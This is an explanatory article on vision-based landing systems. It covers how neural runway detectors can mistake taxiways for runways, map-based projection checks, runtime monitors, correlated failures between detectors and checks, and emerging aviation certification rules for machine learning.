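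An earlier bill, H.R. 6850 in the U.S. Congress that ended in January 2025, did address alignment. It would have had the FAA help develop an intended-runway alert and then require it on airliners landing at certain airports in Class B and Class C airspace. The bill closely followed A-18-26 but left out private aircraft, an exclusion that would have met most of AOPA's objections.

The ROTOR Act could still help indirectly. Honeywell sells its SURF-A traffic alerts as an upgrade to the EGPWS and the airborne collision avoidance system, and the EGPWS also runs SmartRunway. An airline that upgrades those computers to meet the 2031 deadline could activate the alignment alerts at the same time, but the bill as described would not require this.

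## Checking a learned runway detector against an airport map

In vision-based landing, a camera on the aircraft photographs the ground ahead, and software uses each picture to work out the aircraft's position relative to the runway. The software depends on a learned runway detector, a neural network trained to find runways in images. The network can wrongly mark a taxiway as a runway, much as pilots sometimes line up with a taxiway by mistake. Stored maps like those used for cockpit and tower alerts could also help catch the network's error.

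*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) describes a landing system of this kind at Airbus. Unlike the instrument landing system, it needs no ground transmitters, and it does not rely directly on satellite navigation. It could therefore keep working through jamming that disables RAAS and SmartRunway, although adding a map check that needs a satellite position would lose part of that advantage.

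### From four corners to a position

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three stages. First, a network draws a box around the runway. Software then finds the runway's four corners inside the box. Finally, a calculation that needs no machine learning uses the corners to work out the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation).

In a simple camera model, a point a distance *s* to the side of the camera's line of sight and a distance *d* ahead appears *f × s/d* pixels from the centre of the picture, where *f* depends on the lens and the sensor. The LARD 2.0 images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees, so *f* is about 887. A point 400 feet to the side appears 58 pixels from the centre at one nautical mile and 12 pixels at five.

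To find the pose, the software reverses this calculation. It takes the surveyed coordinates of the runway's corners and searches for the pose that would put them closest to where the network found them in the image. Four corners give eight measurements, a horizontal and a vertical position for each. The pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. If inertial sensors supply the orientation, only three unknowns remain and two corners can be enough.

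Small errors in locating a runway's corners matter more at a distance. With the orientation known, one pixel is about 7 feet sideways at one nautical mile and 34 feet at five. The original dataset, *LARD* (2023), labelled each runway by its four corners despite this sensitivity, partly because those labels worked for landing videos with no information about the camera.

### Why a taxiway can fit

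The calculated position is correct only if the detected corners belong to the intended runway. Suppose an aircraft is correctly lined up with runway 18R, but the network marks a surface of the same size 400 feet to the left. The software matches that surface's corners to the coordinates of 18R and places the aircraft 400 feet right of the runway centreline. An autopilot following this position would steer left until the aircraft was lined up with the wrong surface, and the camera system would then show it as lined up with 18R.

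Checking the corners against each other does not reveal this error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check, adapted from the test that satellite receivers use to find a faulty satellite. The software calculates the pose from the detected corners, projects the runway's known corners into the picture from that pose, and measures the gaps between the projected and detected corners. It scales each gap by the network's estimate of its uncertainty and adds up the squares. With eight measurements and six unknowns, ordinary errors should produce sums that follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. A sum much larger than expected under that distribution suggests a fault.

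This check works well when some of the corners are wrong. In one picture, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres (about 600 feet) too close. No pose could fit both the correct near corners and the incorrect far ones, so the gaps were large. When the researchers applied the same error to their validation images, the sums were clearly separate from those for normal predictions.

But Valentin and colleagues point out that if the errors in all the corners are perfectly correlated, the gaps can vanish, and the test then cannot detect the fault. A detector that marks a different surface of the same shape makes this kind of error, because all four corners move together.

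Taxiways are usually narrower than the runways beside them, but whether the test can detect this difference depends on where the network places the ends. A stretch of taxiway 75 feet wide and 4,000 feet long looks exactly like a runway 150 feet wide and 8,000 feet long seen from twice as far away and twice as high. If the network marks such a stretch, every gap is zero and the test does not detect the difference.

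If the taxiway is 8,000 feet long and the network marks all of it, the marked shape doesn't match the mapped runway's. At one nautical mile, a pose that fits the width of the near end makes the far end about two pixels too wide in a LARD 2.0 image. Valentin and colleagues reported a typical uncertainty of about one pixel per coordinate, so a two-pixel mismatch could easily be mistaken for noise. A higher-resolution camera would make the mismatch easier to detect.

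Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, explain the same limit using protection levels, which are bounds on the pose error that should hold with a stated probability even if the test has missed a fault. The aircraft stops using the camera when the bound exceeds the largest safe error. Some combinations of corner errors change the estimated pose without increasing the gaps, so the bound would be infinite if any fault were possible. Engineers therefore have to list the faults they consider and assign each a probability. A bound calculated for one bad corner does not cover the case where the detector has marked the four corners of a taxiway instead of the runway's.

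### Projecting the intended runway into the picture

A map check can avoid this problem if it uses a pose that does not come from the detected corners:

1. The software reads the intended runway and looks up its four corners in the database.
2. It takes the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and its orientation from inertial sensors.
3. From these, it calculates where the four corners should appear in the picture.
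4. It measures the gap between each calculated corner and the one the network found.
5. If the gaps exceed a threshold, it rejects the detection.

The map check and the test by Valentin and colleagues both project known runway corners into the picture. Their test uses the pose that best fits the detection, which can hide a shift of the whole runway. The map check uses a separate pose, so a sideways shift remains visible.

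A taxiway 400 feet from the runway appears about 3.8 degrees to the side at one nautical mile and 0.75 degrees at five. A half-degree error in the aircraft's heading moves all the calculated corners by half a degree at any distance. That is 13 percent of the angle between the taxiway and the runway at one nautical mile and two-thirds of it at five. A sideways position error of 50 feet, however, is one-eighth of the 400-foot separation at any distance.

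To choose a threshold, a designer needs to know how large the gap could be on the correct runway and how small it could be on the taxiway. The table is based on assumed errors of up to 50 feet in sideways position, half a degree in heading and two pixels (0.13 degrees) in the detected corners, added together as a worst case.

| Distance | Gap on the taxiway with no errors | Largest gap on the correct runway | Smallest gap on the taxiway | Can a threshold separate them? |
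|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nautical mile | 3.8° | 1.1° | 2.7° | Yes |
| 2 nautical miles | 1.9° | 0.9° | 1.0° | Barely |
| 3 nautical miles | 1.3° | 0.8° | 0.5° | No |
| 5 nautical miles | 0.75° | 0.72° | 0.03° | No |

With these errors, the check becomes fully reliable at about 2.2 nautical miles, nearly a minute before a jet at 140 knots reaches the threshold. SmartRunway's taxiway caution sounds about 16 seconds before the threshold. Reducing the heading error to a tenth of a degree would extend the check's range to just over six nautical miles. At long range, a better heading source would therefore help more than a better position source. For a parallel runway 750 feet away, the range is about 4.9 nautical miles even with the half-degree heading error.

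Adding the worst-case errors together is cautious, because they will rarely all be large and in the same direction. A statistical test would divide the gap by its expected variation and accept a small, known rate of mistakes. It would have to treat a heading error as common to all four corners, because averaging over the corners does not reduce it. Averaging over many pictures does not reduce it either if the error persists. A camera mounted at a slightly wrong angle has the same effect. Klushyn and colleagues found that camera calibration errors were one reason their position uncertainties were less accurate than their corner uncertainties.

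The check also needs the aircraft's heading, the direction its nose points, which differs from its direction of travel in a crosswind. In a 20-knot wind from the side, an aircraft flying at 140 knots has to point about eight degrees into the wind to stay on the centreline. Software that used the satellite track instead of the heading would then reject nearly every correct detection.

Because the check starts from the intended runway, it can catch a taxiway or an open parallel runway, the second of which SmartRunway's caution misses. For the same reason, it will reject a correct detection if nobody has entered a late runway change. If the aircraft loses its satellite position, the check cannot run, so the software should report that it has no result instead of treating the detection as verified.

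### Comparing width, distance and height

At one nautical mile, a 75-foot taxiway appears 0.7 degrees wide and a 150-foot runway 1.4 degrees. If the software takes the taxiway for the runway, the distance it calculates from the apparent width will be two nautical miles, twice the true distance. A second check can therefore compare the distance calculated from the width with the distance from another source, and reject the detection if the ratio of the first to the second is well above one.

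Heading errors have almost no effect on this check because they shift both edges of the surface together. Its main limitation is image resolution. In a LARD 2.0 image, the taxiway is about 11 pixels wide at one nautical mile and the runway is about 22 pixels wide. At five nautical miles, they are about 2 and 4 pixels wide, so an error of one pixel at each edge could make one look like the other.

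The width can also be checked against height, without satellite navigation. For the 4,000-foot stretch of taxiway, the estimated height doubles along with the distance. An aircraft on a normal descent is about 370 feet up at one nautical mile, but the camera system would put it at about 740. A radio altimeter, which measures height by reflecting radio waves off the ground, would reveal the difference, provided the ground below is about level with the airport.

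Parallel runways often have the same width, so the width check cannot tell them apart. Paved shoulders can also make a taxiway look wider than it is. The width check is therefore most useful as a backup to the projection check, particularly when the heading is poor.

### Three kinds of runtime monitor

The projection and width checks are runtime monitors, which are separate checks that can reject a system's output during operation. Most research on monitoring neural networks takes a different approach. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into three kinds and tests one of each on runway detection.

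An operating-conditions monitor checks whether a system is being used in the conditions it was designed for. The researchers' version used the aircraft's position and orientation to check that it was inside a landing cone, which extended three nautical miles from the runway and four degrees to either side. They assumed that sensors like GPS and an inertial unit would supply the data.

An unfamiliar-input monitor checks whether a picture resembles the training images. This one measured brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejected pictures with extreme values.

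A model-behaviour monitor looks for signs of an error in the network itself. The researchers recorded the values in the network's last layer when it detected runways correctly, grouped them, and drew boundaries around the groups. During operation, the monitor rejected any detection whose values fell outside all the boundaries.

The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small, fast network for finding objects in images. The researchers trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted a detection as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least 70 percent of the total area the two boxes covered. Without a monitor, the network made an error on 20.2 percent of the images.

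Dario and colleagues used three measures. Safety gain is the share of all images on which the monitor correctly rejected an error. Residual hazard is the share on which it missed one, and availability cost is the share on which it rejected a correct result. The last column in the table shows the residual hazard divided by the share of images that the monitor accepted.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
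|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the three kinds complement each other. But the monitors also rejected 39 percent of the correct results. Rejecting images at random would leave the error rate among accepted images at 20.2 percent, and the three monitors reduced it only to 17.7 percent. The model-behaviour monitor alone achieved most of that improvement, while reducing availability only about a fifth as much. The researchers conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

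The unfamiliar-input monitor did much better in a second experiment, in which the researchers added blur, fog, noise or excess brightness to the images. With the strongest noise, the network made errors on 81.6 percent of the images. The monitor caught every error by rejecting every image, which is reasonable when the picture is that bad. The model-behaviour monitor caught errors on only 4.7 percent of the same images. The unfamiliar-input monitor was weaker against moderate frosted blur, where it caught errors on 6.0 percent of the images and missed them on 32.7 percent.

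### Which monitor would catch a clear taxiway?

The experiment did not test taxiways separately, and many of the errors may have been boxes drawn too loosely around the right runway. Each monitor's design still suggests how it would handle a sharp, well-lit taxiway that the network has marked as a runway.

The unfamiliar-input monitor would almost certainly accept the picture. An ordinary view of an airport often includes both the runway and the taxiway, and the picture's brightness and detail do not depend on which one the network marks.

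The operating-conditions monitor checks the aircraft's position but not the network's detections. If the aircraft is on the correct path, the monitor won't flag a problem until the faulty guidance has pulled the aircraft out of the cone. If the aircraft is already lined up with a taxiway 400 feet from the runway, and the cone's sides start at the runway threshold, the aircraft stays within the four-degree limit until it is 0.94 nautical miles from the threshold, a distance a jet at 140 knots covers in about 24 seconds.

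The model-behaviour monitor has a better chance of catching this error, because a taxiway could produce different values from a runway. However, the network may have misidentified the taxiway because its values were similar to a runway's.

The projection check fits best with what Dario and colleagues call consistency-based methods, a type of model-behaviour monitor that they describe but did not test. These methods look for implausible results, such as an oddly shaped box or an object that appears and disappears between pictures. A taxiway can have a plausible shape and stay in view throughout the approach, so the method also needs outside information about where the intended runway should be.

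### What predicted uncertainty leaves out

A network can also estimate how accurate its predicted runway corners are. Klushyn and colleagues added this ability to a trained detector without changing its predictions. The layers they added predict an ellipse for each corner that should contain the true corner with a chosen probability. The researchers used more than a million real images from cameras on aircraft, recorded by day and night from about 6,000 metres (3.2 nautical miles) before the runway until touchdown.

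On images like those used in training, the ellipses were about the right size. But in fog at Charlotte, the detector failed in several pictures and the predicted uncertainty did not consistently increase. The researchers warn that this could mislead the software that combines the camera position with satellite, inertial and other data, because that software gives more weight to measurements with less uncertainty.

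A clear taxiway could cause the same problem in good weather. The researchers assessed the ellipses only where they could match a detection to a real runway, because they can't measure a corner's error if the network marked the wrong object. The predicted uncertainty therefore describes how precisely the network located a corner, assuming it found a runway. The corners of a sharply visible taxiway could have small ellipses, and the landing system would then give them more weight than the corners of a hazy runway.

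Conformal prediction offers a more formal guarantee. Engineers typically run the detector on images set aside for this purpose, measure its errors, and enlarge its boxes enough to contain the runway in, say, 95 percent of cases. The guarantee holds on average for new images that resemble those set aside. According to Bougacha and colleagues, Zouzou and colleagues applied this approach to runway detectors and proposed an accuracy score that accounts for the guarantee.

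The guarantee gives the projection check a measured allowance for the detector's error, but it can't replace the check. Enlarging a box around a taxiway by a few pixels will not make it include a runway 58 pixels away, and a 95 percent guarantee allows the detector to be wrong in the remaining 5 percent of cases. If a particular taxiway is among those failures, the detector may mark it as the runway on every approach to that airport.

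### Testing the check on LARD 2.0

Researchers need images with several plausible landing surfaces to test how well a map check works. The original LARD dataset covered only airports with one runway. LARD 2.0, which Bougacha and colleagues released openly, has about 110,000 synthetic images of 260 airports, most of them with more than one runway. The images come from three virtual globes and two flight simulators. About half of the airports are reserved for testing, so a detector cannot score well by memorising the airports it was trained on.

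The dataset labels a runway as a target if the aircraft is inside that runway's approach cone, which extends three degrees to either side. An aircraft lined up with one of two runways 750 feet apart is inside both cones when it is more than about 2.4 nautical miles away. A detector that finds both runways at that distance is correct by the dataset's rules, so other software has to choose the intended one.

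Detectors also find runways they were not trained to find. Bougacha and colleagues labelled a second group of runways for which the aircraft was somewhat outside the approach cone. A detector trained without these runways as targets still found 4,632 of the 8,178, more than half. Training on a narrow approach cone is therefore a poor way to make a network ignore neighbouring runways.

The scenario files give the target runway and the exact pose for each image. A tester could treat the target as the intended runway, add realistic errors to the position and heading, and count how often the projection check accepts the target and rejects its neighbours. *PASS* (2026), a simulator for developing landing-safety algorithms, similarly records the true camera pose and the runway's corners independently of any detector, and lets users choose their own monitor.

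Testing with taxiways would take more work because the LARD 2.0 labels cover only runways. A tester would have to add taxiway coordinates to identify detections on taxiways, which matter most. The image generator accepts custom flight paths, so a tester could simulate approaches to taxiways like those at Seattle and San Francisco. The current images show only clear daylight, but the two flight simulators can also produce darkness and bad weather.

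To build the dataset, Bougacha and colleagues started from an open database of runway corners. They found that its coordinates were usually a few metres off, and sometimes more after an airport had repainted its markings. An error of 5 metres is about 0.15 degrees at one nautical mile, much smaller than the 3.8-degree gap to a taxiway, so a map that is too inaccurate for labelling images can still be accurate enough to reject the wrong surface.

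### From a 2023 proposal to flight tests

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) had already proposed checking the runway's identity. It outlined a landing system with a health monitor whose checks would include "Is this the expected runway?" The monitor would also check the detector's confidence, the geometry of the corners and whether the position had suddenly jumped. Other parts of the aircraft would compare the camera's result with the instrument landing system and with satellite and inertial navigation.

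Two of the paper's authors worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. The paper describes the design as notional and does not specify how the monitor would perform its check. Its sample safety analysis lists one failure for the detector, "Runway not detected", with a limit of one in 10,000 approaches. Detecting the wrong surface is arguably more dangerous, because the system continues to give guidance and nothing appears to have failed.

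*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes flight tests of vision-based landing guidance that the Swiss company Daedalean carried out with the FAA in Florida in March 2021. A Cessna made 18 approaches on two flights, and the team reported that the system performed well and that they understood the failures. The main components were a network that located the runway, a detector for unfamiliar images, a pose calculation, and software for filtering and tracking. A map check was not listed as a separate component, although one of the others could have included it.

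By June 2025, Daedalean was seeking certification for a different use of its cameras, detecting other aircraft, according to AIN (2025).

The Airbus system has most of what a projection check needs. Its corner coordinates come from aeronautical databases, inertial sensors can supply the aircraft's orientation, and the system can combine camera data with satellite navigation and other sources. Klushyn and colleagues mention that the system also uses the orientation calculated from the corners to monitor the position's integrity, but they do not explain how. Comparing that orientation with the inertial one would not reveal that the detector had mistaken a parallel taxiway of the right shape for the runway, because the calculated orientation would still be correct. The researchers call for further safeguards, including integrity checks at the navigation level, but do not describe a check against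 the intended runway's projected corners. Public evidence that any flown system uses such a check is hard to find.

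## How independent a map cross-check is

A camera-based runway detector and a map check fail for different reasons. Low sun, a wet taxiway or worn paint can cause errors in the detector, but they don't change the aircraft's satellite position or the stored coordinates of runway 18R. An old database can cause errors in the map check without affecting the camera image. The same argument supports cockpit alerts. Sunlight reflecting off wet pavement helped mislead the Seattle crew in 2015, but it could not have affected a computer that compares coordinates. If the causes really are separate, the detector and the map check should almost never fail on the same approach.

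### What a small correlation does

Let *p* be the probability that the detector marks the wrong surface on an approach, and *q* the probability that the map check would accept a wrong surface on that approach. The probability that both happen is

*P* = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

where *r* is the correlation between the two failures. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together. The table uses *p* = *q* = 0.001.

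| Correlation *r* | Both fail | Share of detector errors that the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 approach in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.1 between the two systems' failures makes joint failure about a hundred times more likely than independence would. A single shared cause that defeats both systems on one approach in 10,000 is enough to produce this correlation. Improving the two systems separately would then barely reduce joint failures, because even if engineers removed every other fault, both systems would still fail together on one approach in 10,000.

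A low *r* is also easy to misread when the two failure rates differ. If the detector errs on one approach in 100 and the check fails on one in 10,000, *r* cannot exceed about 0.1, even if every failure of the check coincides with a detector error.

### Why testing cannot settle it

To be 95 percent confident that joint failures are rarer than one in a million, a tester needs about three million approaches without a joint failure. At 1,000 approaches a day, that takes more than eight years. Ruling out a correlation of 0.1 takes about 30,000 approaches, and ruling out 0.01 takes about 270,000. Daedalean's 2021 flight tests included only 18 approaches. Durand and colleagues' final test set for their runway detector had 3,488 images from nine flights, but images from one landing share the same light, runway and map.

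A simulator can supply millions of approaches, but it won't reproduce shared causes that nobody thought to model, and those are the main worry.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached a similar conclusion about conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argued that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need. They also thought the subjective arguments for independence were too weak for engineers to assume it.

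### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The classic evidence on separate development comes from a 1986 experiment on N-version programming, a method in which several programmers write software from one specification and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it.

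The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 percent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, about 126 cases with shared failures would be expected.

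Some pairs were far worse than that average. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. The correlation between them is about 0.59. Versions 6 and 22 failed together 15 times against an expected 11, which is close to independent. Testing only versions 6 and 22 would not have shown a designer that versions 8 and 20 fail together.

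The shared faults came from the difficulty of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two orders. Knight and Leveson did not attribute either mistake to the specification.

Students wrote the programs, which were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and the experiment covered only one application. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the result might not extend to others. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The narrow finding that separate development did not produce independent failures here is hard to dispute, because the programs failed together far more often than chance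 would explain.

The question is practical again because language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). If one model writes all the versions, there is less reason to expect them to be independent than when 27 students wrote them.

A map check should do better than any of these. The 27 programs received identical inputs and did the same job, while a detector and a map check use different data and calculations, so a misunderstanding of geometry in one need not appear in the other. As with the programs, though, some cases are hard for both. Construction at an airport can change how the pavement looks and put the map out of date on the same night.

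### Evidence from neural networks

Direct measurements of how often separately trained runway detectors fail on the same approach are hard to find. Any gaps or labelling errors in a set of training images would affect both detectors trained on it, so a second network is probably a weaker monitor than a map.

The experiment by Dario and colleagues gives some idea of how correlated different monitors are. Their three monitors caught 23, 20 and 20 percent of the detector's errors when used alone. Together they caught 48 percent, close to the 51 percent expected if they caught errors independently. Each pair also came close to the independent prediction. This is encouraging for combining a map check with other monitors, because these three drew on different information.

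The results were less encouraging for the monitor that used the network's internal values. It caught about 20 percent of the errors on ordinary images but only 6 percent under the heaviest noise, when the network was wrong on most images. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor tied to the network is more sensitive to whatever disrupts the network. The effect depended on the kind of image damage, and the same monitor caught 34 percent of the errors under the strongest excess brightness. A single value of *r* would hide this variation. Because the errors were so common, the results are also weak evidence about correlation among failures that happen once in 1,000 approaches.

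### What the detector and the map check share

Since nobody can measure *r* well, engineers have to look for the shared causes directly. A map check has several.

| Shared item | How one fault can defeat both | Possible separation |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | The software uses it to choose a runway in the picture, then to check the choice | A different position source for the check |
| Runway database | Guidance and check both use the same wrong corners | A second database from a different survey |
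| Training labels | The network learns the errors in the database that the check uses | Labels drawn by people from the pictures |
| Intended-runway entry | Guidance and check both aim at the wrong runway | A separate record, such as the tower's |
| Pilot or software that must act | Nobody acts on a correct rejection | A response that a second system can start |

A detector finds runways using only the picture, but when it finds two parallel runways, other software has to pick one using the satellite position. Suppose an aircraft is correctly lined up with 18R, and 18L is 750 feet to its left. If the satellite position is wrong by 750 feet to the right, the software calculates that 18R should appear where 18L is, so it picks 18L. The map check passes this choice because it repeats the same comparison with the same wrong position.

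The database can cause a similar failure before the aircraft flies, because a detector trained on labels made from its coordinates could learn its errors. Bougacha and colleagues used runway corner coordinates to label their training images automatically, and found that an error of a few metres made a label unusable. They corrected the coordinates by taking an image of each runway end from directly above in the virtual globe or simulator, and locating the threshold stripes with a network trained on 500 hand-labelled images.

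An error of a few metres would not hide a taxiway, but a larger one might. If a database still lists a runway that the airport has turned into a taxiway, automatic labelling trains the network to recognise that taxiway as a runway, and a map check using the same database will not catch the error. The risk is greatest when the training images include the airports where the aircraft will fly. Durand and colleagues recommend including them, which they call "healthy" overfitting, and trained on all 65 airports in their company's network. People labelled the runways in their images by hand, so the labels and the map check do not share a database.

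Even when everything works, a map check can't catch a wrong intended-runway entry, because both systems follow that entry and so don't disagree. The cockpit comparison of runway names has the same limit. A map check can still catch errors of perception.

### When satellite navigation is lost

Jamming is one of the best reasons to land with a camera, but it also removes the position that the map check needs. Durand and colleagues would also compare the camera with other sources, but if the runway has no instrument landing system, only inertial navigation is left.

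Inertial navigation keeps working without GPS, but it drifts. If it drifts one nautical mile an hour, all of it sideways, the position is off by about 200 feet after two minutes. That is half the distance to a taxiway 400 feet away, so the check can no longer separate the two surfaces even if everything else is perfect. For a parallel runway 750 feet away, the check reaches this limit after about 3.7 minutes. A jet at 140 knots flies the last five nautical miles in a little over two minutes, so the check could still work if GPS is lost on final approach. If GPS was lost 30 minutes earlier, the error would be about 3,000 feet.

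An average over all approaches hides this problem. The failure rate that matters is the one in the conditions where people will rely on the system. If one approach in 100 takes place without GPS and the check gives no result on those, a detector that errs once in 1,000 approaches makes an unchecked error once in 100,000, which may be tolerable. But if the crew uses the camera only when GPS has failed, every one of those approaches is unchecked, and the rate is one in 1,000.

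When GPS is lost, the navigation software can use the camera to correct the inertial drift. But if the map check takes its position from that software, it is no longer independent of the detector. A detector locked onto a taxiway would gradually pull the estimated position sideways until the projected runway lay on top of the taxiway, and the check would accept the detection. The check therefore needs a position estimated without the camera, even if that position is less accurate.

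Spoofing has the opposite effect. The false position is still available, so the check rejects a correct detection and disables the backup the crew needs.

The check of apparent width against radio altitude still works without satellites. Tower alerts are a better safeguard where they exist. ATAP and ARV can use ground sensors and a separate map, so they share fewer data sources with a camera-guided aircraft than most onboard checks do.

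### What aviation practice asks for

Aircraft makers look for shared causes of failure using common-cause analysis, part of ARP4761, the industry's guide to safety assessment. Engineers check whether equipment installed close together could fail together, and whether one outside event, such as a fire or lightning strike, could damage several systems. They also check whether failures they have treated as independent have a common origin in design, manufacture or maintenance. For a map check, this last check should reveal the shared database and runway entry.

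The sample safety analysis by Durand and colleagues allows a missed runway on one approach in 10,000 but a wrong aircraft position on only one in 10 million. If the detector also marked the wrong surface on one approach in 10,000, the other checks could miss no more than one in 1,000 of those errors. If just 1 percent of the errors had a cause that also defeated the other checks, wrong positions would occur ten times as often as the analysis allows.

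Those two limits correspond to different assurance levels, which run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. The limit on wrong positions corresponds to level B and the limit on missed runways to level C. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, EASA will at first accept no machine learning at level A or B, and it won't lower the level just because the network is one part of a larger system. A developer who wants to treat a landing detector as level C therefore has to show that the other checks are independent enough to catch its errors.

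Detailed requirements for the monitors do not yet seem to exist. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and avionics makers, list runtime monitors among the ways "being explored" to show compliance. A joint group from two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing the main standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Its first release will cover only levels C and D. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with its supporting information and use cases to follow in mid-2027.

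EASA's own rules are also unfinished. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency still had to respond to comments on its proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggested asking developers how they will detect degraded performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour once a system is in service. A developer could answer all of these useful questions without showing that a monitor and its detector fail independently.

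### Responding to a disagreement

Existing alerts check the actions of people, who can interpret the alert. A pilot who hears "Caution taxiway" can look for threshold stripes, ask the controller, or remember that the runway is new. The pilot is therefore a third source of evidence. Software with one camera result and one map result has no third source unless designers provide it, so it cannot determine which result is wrong when the two conflict.

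Pilots can also explain away a correct warning. The Seattle crew did something similar when an instrument showed the aircraft off to one side. Software with a fixed rule would have acted on the deviation, so in this respect an automated system could benefit more from an independent check than pilots do.

The rule has to cover what happens after a disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe two older systems that had to handle this. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and if their outputs differed by more than a set amount for a set time, the system disconnected. The crew could still land safely using backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system, disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Neither system had to determine which program was right, because each had a safe state to fall back on.

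For a landing aircraft, the nearest equivalent is a go-around, but it cannot keep going around indefinitely. If the cause is an old map, the next approach will produce the same disagreement, and the aircraft will have less fuel each time. The rule therefore needs a limit on attempts and an alternative, such as another runway or an airport with an instrument landing system. It also needs a delay so that one bad picture does not end an approach. At 140 knots, an aircraft travels about 470 feet during a two-second delay.

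False alerts may be less of a problem when a detector identifies the landing surface than when airline pilots do, because pilots line up incorrectly so rarely that false alerts can easily outnumber real ones. If a detector marks the wrong surface once in 1,000 approaches and the check wrongly rejects one approach in 10,000, there are about ten correct alerts for each false one, so an automatic go-around is easier to justify. That ratio falls as detectors make fewer errors.

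In most current proposals a pilot can still take over. In June, EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to advanced automation, in which the human may be elsewhere or not involved at all. Even the tower's more independent check would then need a new last step, because a controller who gets an ATAP alarm has to order the go-around by radio, and a remote operator or the automation would have to carry it out.
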